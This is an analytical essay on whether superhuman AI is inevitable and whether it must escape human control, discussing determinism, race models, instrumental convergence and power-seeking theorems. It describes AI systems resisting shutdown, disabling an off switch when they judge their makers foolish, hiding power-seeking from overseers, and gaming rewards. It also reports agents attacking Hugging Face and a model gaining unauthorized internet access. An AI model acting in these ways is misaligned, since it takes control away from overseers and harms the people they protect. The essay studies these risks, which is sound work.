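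The step to industry is much weaker if it has to hold for every intelligent, dexterous species, because a species might live in the sea, breathe air with too little oxygen for fire, or be solitary. If half of all such species live in conditions like ours, 90% of those industrialize, and none of the others do, then the chance for a species picked at random is 45%. The figure of one half is only a guess, but to reach 90% for all species, a defender would have to believe that nearly all of them are social, live on land and have fire, or that species without these advantages usually find another way to build machines.

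## Must an industrial species build superhuman AI?

An industrial species can make computers, but it doesn't have to use them to build machines that outthink it. Humans are the only known case, and they are still partway through this step. People who consider the step unavoidable usually believe in some form of technological determinism, the view that physics and competition determine which technologies a civilization builds, and that its choices affect little besides the timing.

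### The case for determinism

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, apply an unusually bold form of this view to AI. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom.

Barnett and colleagues start with inventions that more than one person made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a telephone patent on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design. Large language models also seem to have arrived soon after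 they became feasible. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

These inventors worked separately, but they had learned much the same science. Their nearly simultaneous inventions show that once a scientific community has the prerequisites for an invention, somebody soon combines them, but not that every community acquires those prerequisites.

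The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spaniards is better evidence, because their societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, so neither could have copied the other. Both had irrigated fields, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, money, tax officials, a hereditary nobility and professional armies. But both peoples were human, so the comparison has the same weakness as the ten origins of farming. Barnett and colleagues give only one example that crosses species, the eye, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, with a similar lens, iris and retina. Light behaves the same way for every animal, but it is less obvious that every society has the same use for a superhuman machine.

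The argument that an industrial species must build superhuman AI depends on competition. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn coal or gas instead, so Barnett and colleagues think a fairer test is a technology with no good substitute, such as nuclear weapons. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. AI could in principle do any task, so a nation that refused it would fall far behind. AI that helps workers would lose to AI that replaces them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

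The nuclear example supports only part of this. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and many others could build them but haven't. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. So people have been much better at limiting the number and use of these weapons than at preventing the first one. That may not be enough for superhuman AI, which might be dangerous as soon as its makers switch it on, while a warhead does nothing until somebody launches it.

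### Wheels that nobody used

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who cofounded the AI company Workshop Labs, points out a gap in the comparison between Aztecs and Spaniards. People in Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. They had no wheelbarrows either, which the usual explanation, a lack of animals to pull carts, doesn't account for. The Incas loaded cargo onto llamas but never hitched one to a cart. Techniques can also disappear. Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

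A determinist can reply that Mexico City is full of wheels today. Drago considers this reply unfalsifiable, because no delay is long enough to count against it. He makes the same complaint about the word "decisive", because determinists can say that any technology people develop early must offer a decisive advantage and that any technology they leave alone must not.

The complaint is fair against determinism in general but weaker against the inevitability claim, which sets a time limit. Barnett and colleagues also said in advance that AI is one of the decisive technologies. They would be wrong if a species with rival states knew how to build superhuman AI and went 3,000 years without building it.

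Drago also mocks Mechanize for recruiting at the end of its essay, saying that people who believe a future is inevitable shouldn't need to recruit for it. This objection fails because someone can think an event is certain and still want it to come sooner.

In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas objects to how determinists choose their cases. He collects examples of societies that took unexpected paths, such as Cahokia, a large, hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. People often dismiss such societies as not really technological. But defining a "civilization" as a society with writing, metal and monuments guarantees that all civilizations have them.

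Archaeological remains also make societies look more alike than they were. In the second century, the Kushan people built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar. Lightning burned them down, but the stone monuments of the same period survive.

The best answer to Maas, which he discusses himself, comes from the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that technical change was more predictable under capitalism because market competition pushes every firm in similar directions. On this view, we can learn little from Cahokia about what a modern economy will do. Since this step of the claim concerns only species that have already industrialized, a determinist may reasonably set aside older societies. But that leaves only one independent case, because every other industrial country learned from Britain.

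Rivalry does seem to have mattered in that case. In the early 1950s, Soviet publications denounced cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and this ideological opposition delayed its development for a while. Within about ten years the government was promoting it, partly because the United States was pulling ahead in computing.

Drago's most practical argument is that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Governments subsidized solar and wind power when both cost far more than coal, and continued until solar and wind could compete. The Apollo program put people on the moon long before anyone could have made a profit from it. Drago hopes that investors and engineers will likewise favor AI that helps people work over AI that replaces them. This could matter a great deal to people alive today, but a species that builds one kind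 of AI first still has a few thousand years to build the other.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a more careful version of the idea that neglected technologies arrive eventually. His technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. He argues that research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive, but that better instruments and wider knowledge eventually make a neglected technology so easy to develop that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

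Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. One is that a technology might be consistent with physics but too hard to develop, however long people tried. This seems unlikely for AI as intelligent as its makers, because their brains show that matter can be arranged to think that well. Their brains don't show that much better thinking is possible, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit.

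The other possibility is that people could develop the technology but never do, even though research in general continues. A permanent ban on superhuman AI would aim for this outcome. Assuming the conjecture means assuming that such a ban must fail, so it would be circular to cite the conjecture as evidence that a ban would fail.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't prove the inevitability claim. It has no deadline, and it doesn't apply to a species whose research ends, perhaps because a nuclear war reduces the survivors to subsistence farming. Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. A species could know how to build a superhuman AI and never run one, just as many countries know how to build a nuclear weapon but don't have any.

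### Does restraint wear out?

If restraint never gets stronger, the determinist's prediction becomes more likely to come true as time passes. As with MacGowan and Ordway's escape, a constant yearly chance of 0.1% that somebody builds superhuman AI adds up to about 95% over 3,000 years. But if the yearly chance falls smoothly from 0.1%, halving every century, the total over 3,000 years is only about 13%. More than half of that risk comes in the first century, and extending the period to a million years adds almost nothing. The dispute between determinists and their critics is therefore largely about whether restraint gets stronger or weaker with time.

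| How the yearly chance changes after starting at 0.1% | Chance within 3,000 years |
|---|---|
| Doubles every century | Over 99.9% (95% after about 450 years) |
| Stays the same | 95% |
| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300 and so on | 29% |
| Halves every century | 13% |

In the third row, someone eventually builds the AI, because the small yearly chances add up without limit. But the probability that someone has built it doesn't reach 95% for about a million billion years, long after the Sun has died. So even if a species is certain to build the AI eventually, it may not do so within a few thousand years.

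Dangerous systems would probably need less computing power over time, so a ban on large data centers could fail and the yearly chance that someone builds superhuman AI could rise. Knowledge of how to build such systems also leaks, which could raise the chance further.

The main reason to expect it to fall is that a civilization can learn to coordinate. Humanity doesn't act much like a single agent, but it does so more than in 1850, when there were no weapons inspectors and no standing body in which nearly every state could negotiate. If this improvement continued for centuries, people might be able to decide together which technologies to leave alone. That would be one form of the exit in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Detection could help too, if methods for finding secret data centers improved faster than methods for hiding them.

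The starting chance matters as much as how fast it falls. With several rich companies racing to build superhuman AI, 0.1% a year looks far too low for humans today. If the yearly chance started at 5% and halved every century, the chance of ever building it would be over 99.9%. To bring that down to 13%, the yearly chance would have to halve every two years. Gradual improvement might protect a species that was cautious from the beginning, but one already in a race would have to reduce its yearly chance quickly.

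### What racing does

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

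A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity. At $e = 0$, the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win at the same level of safety, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

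$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as this is below 1. If it is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. The table gives the risk of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues when $\mu = 1$, meaning that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows anyone's capability | Risk if everybody knows everyone's |
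|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger. So does information about rivals' progress, because a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. This complicates arms control, since states that agree to hold back need to inspect one another, and the inspections could also reveal who is ahead. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make an agreement harder to reach.

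The model is not evidence that anyone has to build AI, because every team in it is already racing and one always wins. If teams can refuse to build, the best choice can depend on what their rivals do. Suppose two rival states value life without superhuman AI at 0.9, and each sees a 20% chance that whichever AI comes first will cause a disaster. If one state refuses, the other does better by refusing too, since building alone is worth only 0.8. But if one builds, the other does better by joining the race. With enmity at 0.5 and an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0.6 to it, compared with 0.4 for refusing.

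Both outcomes are therefore stable in this example, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If they put the risk of disaster at only 5%, building alone is worth 0.95 and the agreement to refuse is no longer stable. So rivalry doesn't force a species to build superhuman AI if its states take the danger seriously and trust each other to hold back, though this is hard for enemies to do.

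### A species with one government

A world government has no rival to outrun, so in the example above it would compare 0.9 with 0.8 and refuse. Human history suggests that a single authority can stop a technology that divided authorities can't. Ming China ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and no other Chinese court could send the ships instead. Columbus, by contrast, failed to persuade the king of Portugal and got his ships from Spain. But Ming China was only one of many states on the planet, and European ships reached it within a century.

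A species without rival states would still contain people who wanted superhuman AI, perhaps to cure a disease or to overthrow the government. To keep the total chance of someone building it below 10% over 3,000 years, the species would have to keep the yearly chance below about one in 28,000 on average. No human government has lasted 3,000 years, so a ban would have to survive many changes of regime, including takeovers by people who despised those who wrote it. A contented government that valued the status quo at 0.9 and refused the gamble might be followed by a desperate one, facing famine or an approaching asteroid, that valued the status quo at 0.3.

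A taboo on thinking machines might last, since customs can outlast governments. Many Jews have avoided pork for more than 2,000 years, through the loss of their state and dispersal across several continents. But that custom survives even though some people break it every day, whereas a ban on superhuman AI might fail at the first violation.

### Technologies that people have declined

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects real cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of downsides that would mostly fall on others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for three cases that AI Impacts has investigated.

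| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering against global warming | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but earn little credit for speed |

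People sometimes forgo enormous gains, as they have with geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefit.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would risk going out of business as well as being fined. Restraint can also reinforce itself. When countries built fewer reactors, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so reactors stayed expensive and attracted fewer buyers. This is one way the yearly chance that a technology gets built could fall over time.

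AI Impacts's biggest doubt about its own cases of restraint is that developers probably had less to gain than AI companies do. The benefits of geoengineering would be spread over the whole world, so no company was turning down trillions of dollars, whereas AI companies can sell what they build. The restraint was also incomplete, since France kept building reactors when Italy stopped. Partial restraint still helps with nuclear waste, because two reactors are roughly twice as bad as one, but it might not be enough for superhuman AI, because a single system could endanger everyone.

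A taboo can also depend on very few people. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

Human reproductive cloning comes closer to complete abstention. Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. Barnett and colleagues accept this as an apparent counterexample to determinism, but they note that the abstention has lasted only about one human generation. Cloning, like breeding people for intelligence, would also bring benefits too slowly for a country to lose much by abstaining, whereas an AI can start work as soon as it is trained. That speed also makes a lapse harder to correct. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, a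 Chinese court sent him to prison and other scientists didn't rush to follow him. The world had time to react because the number of gene-edited people could not grow quickly.

Scientists have tried to act even earlier with mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked toward creating such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. They urged others not to create them without strong evidence of safety. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than stop its spread, which favors acting this early. But no laboratory can build a mirror bacterium yet, so this restraint hasn't been tested.

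These cases are only a sample. Maas has listed about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, many of which still need proper study. Even a long list can't settle whether an industrial species must build superhuman AI, because every case covers decades or centuries and the claim gives a species thousands of years to build it.

### The AI pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to hold back parts of their own work, though the year started with a move in the other direction. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The race model would predict this for a company with rivals close behind.

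The mood changed in the summer. In July, researchers at the leading companies asked for pacing tools in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

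In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace itself, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of its models gained unauthorized internet access, and said that the pause hurt its competitive position. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests. President Donald Trump, however, vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

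The clearest act of restraint came on November 30, when Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors during the first 14 days after training.

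So Anthropic held back in November even though its rivals were close and its February policy didn't require it to. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time. Still, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety-related work, on top of dozens who have already moved, and Amodei says the delay will get longer if security isn't good enough by January.

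Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day despite the delay, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article. This is weak evidence, since a broker recommended the shares on the same day, but it suggests that a short pause can cost a company less than determinists assume. A pause may even save money, because each new model costs more than the last.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary pauses are enough, and he wants Congress to make limits binding. Competing companies can't easily agree on limits because a joint slowdown might count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether it would be legal. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, disagrees that AI needs to slow down, and his company earns more when others train more models. An American law also wouldn't cover Chinese companies, and Amodei says their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

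### Delay and abstention

None of these pauses was an attempt to give up superhuman AI for good. Anthropic wants to train its next model more safely, and OpenAI continued to launch products. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) carries a headline from early November about OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber, which the company rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Six weeks is about 1/26,000 of 3,000 years. A species could pause that long before every new model and still build superhuman AI well before the deadline.

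OpenAI came closest to promising abstention when it said, on the same day as Anthropic's delay, that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its own future. It proposed a movable cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which companies could raise only after proving that their safeguards worked at the next level. If no company could prove this, a strictly enforced cap would become a permanent ban. But OpenAI expects to raise the cap over time, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong financial incentive to accept the proof.

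Delaying superhuman AI can still change what happens after it is built. The essay *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that not all water reaches the valley. Some is in clouds and mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The essay also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. A species that built superhuman AI a century later might understand it much better, which would lower the risk of losing control of it, even if the delay didn't make building it any less likely.

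A species like ours, with rival states, high rewards for whoever leads, and companies already spending heavily, seems to have about a 90% chance of building superhuman AI within a few thousand years of industrializing, provided it doesn't destroy itself first. Most of the remaining 10% covers cases where the species becomes frightened before a race begins and learns to coordinate faster than the technology gets cheaper. For a contented species with a single government, the chance seems closer to even, and the main uncertainty is whether the next hundred generations would keep to one generation's caution.

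## Must a superhuman AI escape its makers' control?

A species that builds superhuman AI doesn't necessarily lose control of it. The makers might gradually give control away, but to take it against their will, an AI would need both the ability to resist them and a reason to.

It is easier to grant that a superhuman AI would be able to escape. An AI better than its makers at nearly every mental task would presumably also be better at finding weak points in whatever confined it. The forum essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* uses a team video game to illustrate how a steady advantage adds up. If every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning, a player 12,000 points above the rest has odds of 6,561 to 1. The essay also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition, which makes building something more intelligent than humans the same as giving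 up control.

The conclusion follows from that definition without any evidence. But the AI's odds of winning matter only if it opposes its makers, and a chess program that can beat any human will still lose to a child if its owner sets it to lose. The philosophy paper *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* reconstructs the usual case for existential risk and finds the same assumption at the start, in the premise that superintelligence "would be out of human control". The inevitability claim needs a reason why the AI would oppose its makers, and that reason must be general enough to apply to machines built by species we know nothing about.

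### Any goal, but similar means

The general argument combines two ideas that Bostrom made well known. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. A goal here is any outcome that a system reliably acts to bring about, whether or not it feels anything, and a final goal is one it pursues for its own sake. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI that is as intelligent as you like and whose only final goal is to make paperclips or dance the Macarena.

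Orthogonality is less alarming than it may sound because, if the thesis is true, intelligence won't make a machine ambitious, though makers can't count on it to make the machine kind either. Zador and LeCun relied on the same separation of intelligence from goals when they argued that AI need not share the primate drive for dominance.

The argument for this danger rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that whatever an agent is trying to do, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and has more resources and knowledge. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to stop its makers from switching it off or changing the goal, which are the main ways they could correct their mistake.

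Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would try to keep its goals. Gallow finds that rational agents have some bias toward preserving their desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. If so, an AI could let its makers retrain it without being irrational.

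Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. He could do a lot with a billion dollars, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Likewise, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire advanced technology or hoard resources, since that would delay the milk. It would still have a reason to stay on until it delivered the milk.

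### One outcome against three

Suppose an agent can either let its makers shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we give each of the four outcomes an independent random value. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the one the agent values most. Three of the four require it to stay on, so staying on is best 75% of the time.

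Even if the agent has no will to live, staying on is usually its better choice in this example because it leaves more options. But the result depends on the details, as the table shows for values drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

| Version of the example | Chance that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| Staying on lets the agent choose among three outcomes | 75% |
| Staying on lets it choose among 99 outcomes | 99% |
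| Staying on leads to one of three outcomes, but chance decides which | 50% |
| The agent can choose among three, but resisting shutdown costs it 0.25 | About 50% |
| The agent can choose among three, but the makers replace shutdown with nine harmless outcomes it can also choose among | 25% |

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general version of the first result. It models a world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states with rules for how each action moves the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a score, and a policy specifies the agent's action in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

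Turner and colleagues don't need to assume that all goals are equally likely. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its scores among the states. In the example above, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes give the highest value to something other than shutdown. The general theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time. For any starting scores, at least as many shufflings favor ending up somewhere else as favor shutdown.

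They apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If the maze and ghosts stay the same but the scoring changes, dying immediately is still usually a mistake, because a living player can reach thousands of other situations.

They also give a formal definition of power, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from a given state $s$:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

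Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onward under reward function $R$, and the average is over many reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for starting in $s$, because the agent can't change it. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

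The theorem is about optimal policies, and nobody can train an optimal policy for anything as complicated as the real world. A trained system does what its training has disposed it to do, which might include reliably stopping when told to, even if a perfect maximizer of the same reward would refuse. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, although they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also point out that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, whereas the theorem considers shuffled versions of one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

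### What random goals leave out

Gallow also starts with an agent whose desires are random, but his results are less alarming. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, random desires are just as likely to favor one as the other. This is consistent with the 75% figure, because the advantage of staying on comes entirely from being able to choose among the three outcomes later. If chance picked the outcome instead, the expected value of staying on would be an average of the three, which is as likely to be below the value of shutdown as above it.

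Gallow accepts that agents are biased toward preserving their desires and toward acts that give them more choices later, and he also finds a bias toward leaving less to chance. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources or self-improvement. An AI that would disrupt the world might leave more to chance by staying on than by shutting down. The biases can also be small. In one of his illustrations, an agent with three options picks the one that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time and the one that leaves most to chance about 29%.

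Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting outcomes. He imagines makers replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an AI can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem of Turner and colleagues implies that most shufflings of rewards favor entering it. The makers could then keep their AI under control by telling it about Dreamland. This seems too easy, presumably because a sensible agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. But if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the counting argument that an AI will avoid shutdown is also doubtful.

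Thorstad's other example is a person who helps an old lady across the street when he could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of rearranging his values among these four outcomes would make him prefer a crime. But this doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out decent, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random.

Counting goals therefore can't replace an account of where goals come from. But Dreamland doesn't remove a more ordinary worry. Makers build AI to do things in the world, such as curing a disease. An AI with that goal would have a reason to stay out of Dreamland, however large it was, because there are no patients there. An ordinary goal, and not only a random one, is enough to make an AI avoid shutdown if the goal doesn't specify when to stop.

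An AI that wants to avoid shutdown would not necessarily go to extremes to prevent it. Thorstad notes that most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe holds only if agents want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors. But an AI could escape control without obliterating anyone. Even one that cared a good deal about its makers could disable the off switch if it thought they were about to use it foolishly.

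In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that the instrumental argument contains some truth but often predicts little, because we can't always say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, a factory might do more for a manufacturer than a year of free time would, but less for a novelist. He thinks the argument predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked couldn't be in a better position, whatever its goal. A superhuman AI might come close to having such power, so instrumental convergence may predict more about the machines described in the inevitability claim than about present ones.

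### Goals that nobody chose

Engineers shape an AI's goals through training, in which they repeatedly adjust the system so that behavior that scores well becomes more likely. This gives them a great deal of influence over the system's behavior but less over the goals behind it.

An AI's makers sometimes reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent that was told to minimize the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top when the system let go, so it learned to turn the red brick upright instead.

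Even when the reward is right, the system may learn a different goal. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also came to value the keys themselves. During training, the two goals led to much the same behavior, so the difference didn't show in its score. In a new environment with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Similarly, a student might get top marks because she loves the subject, wants a good job or fears her parents, and her teacher may not find out which until the exams are over.

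*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* rejects this argument. It argues that an optimizer produces exactly what you optimize for, and that any surprise means only that you misunderstood what you were optimizing for. That may be true, but makers who misunderstand this still end up with a machine whose goal they didn't want.

A more practical reply is that makers can test their systems and correct them. They can put the key collector in a room full of keys, notice the problem and retrain it. Thorstad adds that training on a wider range of situations makes such mistakes less likely, and that a model trained on text about nearly everything humans know is unlikely to confuse keys with chests. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living human a tumor to speed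 up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that penalizing power-seeking whenever somebody notices it could teach an AI to hide it. Seeking power often helps a system get results that earn reward, so the system may learn to seek power only when nobody is watching closely. Its makers would then stop seeing the behavior, even though the goal behind it remained.

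GPT-4o's answer is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a system can know what its makers want and still not do it, just as a student who can explain why cheating is wrong might still cheat.

### Wolves and dogs

In "Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans," Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposes another way AI could acquire dangerous goals. Boudry (2025) summarizes the paper in *The Selfish Machine* and argues against it.

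Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, they must pass on their traits, and those traits must affect how well they survive and reproduce. AI seems to meet these conditions, since models differ, new versions build on old ones, and only some survive in the market. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whatever AI helps them beat their rivals, and to hand it more and more decisions. He thinks the winning systems will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with few moral constraints.

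If he is right, AI can become selfish without starting from an evolutionary past like ours, because competition will make it evolve. The argument should also apply to any species whose members compete, so it appeals to defenders of the inevitability claim.

Boudry, who wrote a longer reply with the philosopher Simon Friederich, answers that AI development is more like domestication. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet most dogs are friendly, because breeders decide which ones reproduce and don't choose the ones that bite. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, but AI companies decide which systems to develop and release, and they hurry to correct a chatbot that behaves dangerously.

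Competition between companies doesn't have to change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety. Boudry thinks the same holds for hostile countries, which may want killer robots but not ones that would kill their own makers.

The comparison with breeding works only if makers can see what they are selecting. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can tell which dogs bite, but selection would also favor an AI that behaved well only when it was being judged. Customers also reward a product for how it treats them, and may not mind or even know if it harms strangers to get its work done.

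Makers also have to keep control of their AI's reproduction. Boudry calls house cats only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI that designed and released its own successors would be in a similar position. Anthropic's promise to keep a new model away from research on more capable successors for its first 14 days is a small step toward preventing this. Boudry agrees that superintelligent AIs could become quite dangerous if people let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment. But the makers would already have given up much of their control by then, so blind selection could make the loss permanent but doesn't explain how it began.

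Selection could also act on the makers' societies. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical countries run by AI, where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One focuses on its people's pleasures, while the other puts more into resources and technology. The second becomes stronger and may take over the first. Domesticating each machine doesn't solve this problem, because the advantage goes to the country that lets its people's needs slow its machines the least.

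### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, offers some evidence about how trained systems behave when they can't do what their makers ask. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems.

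Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

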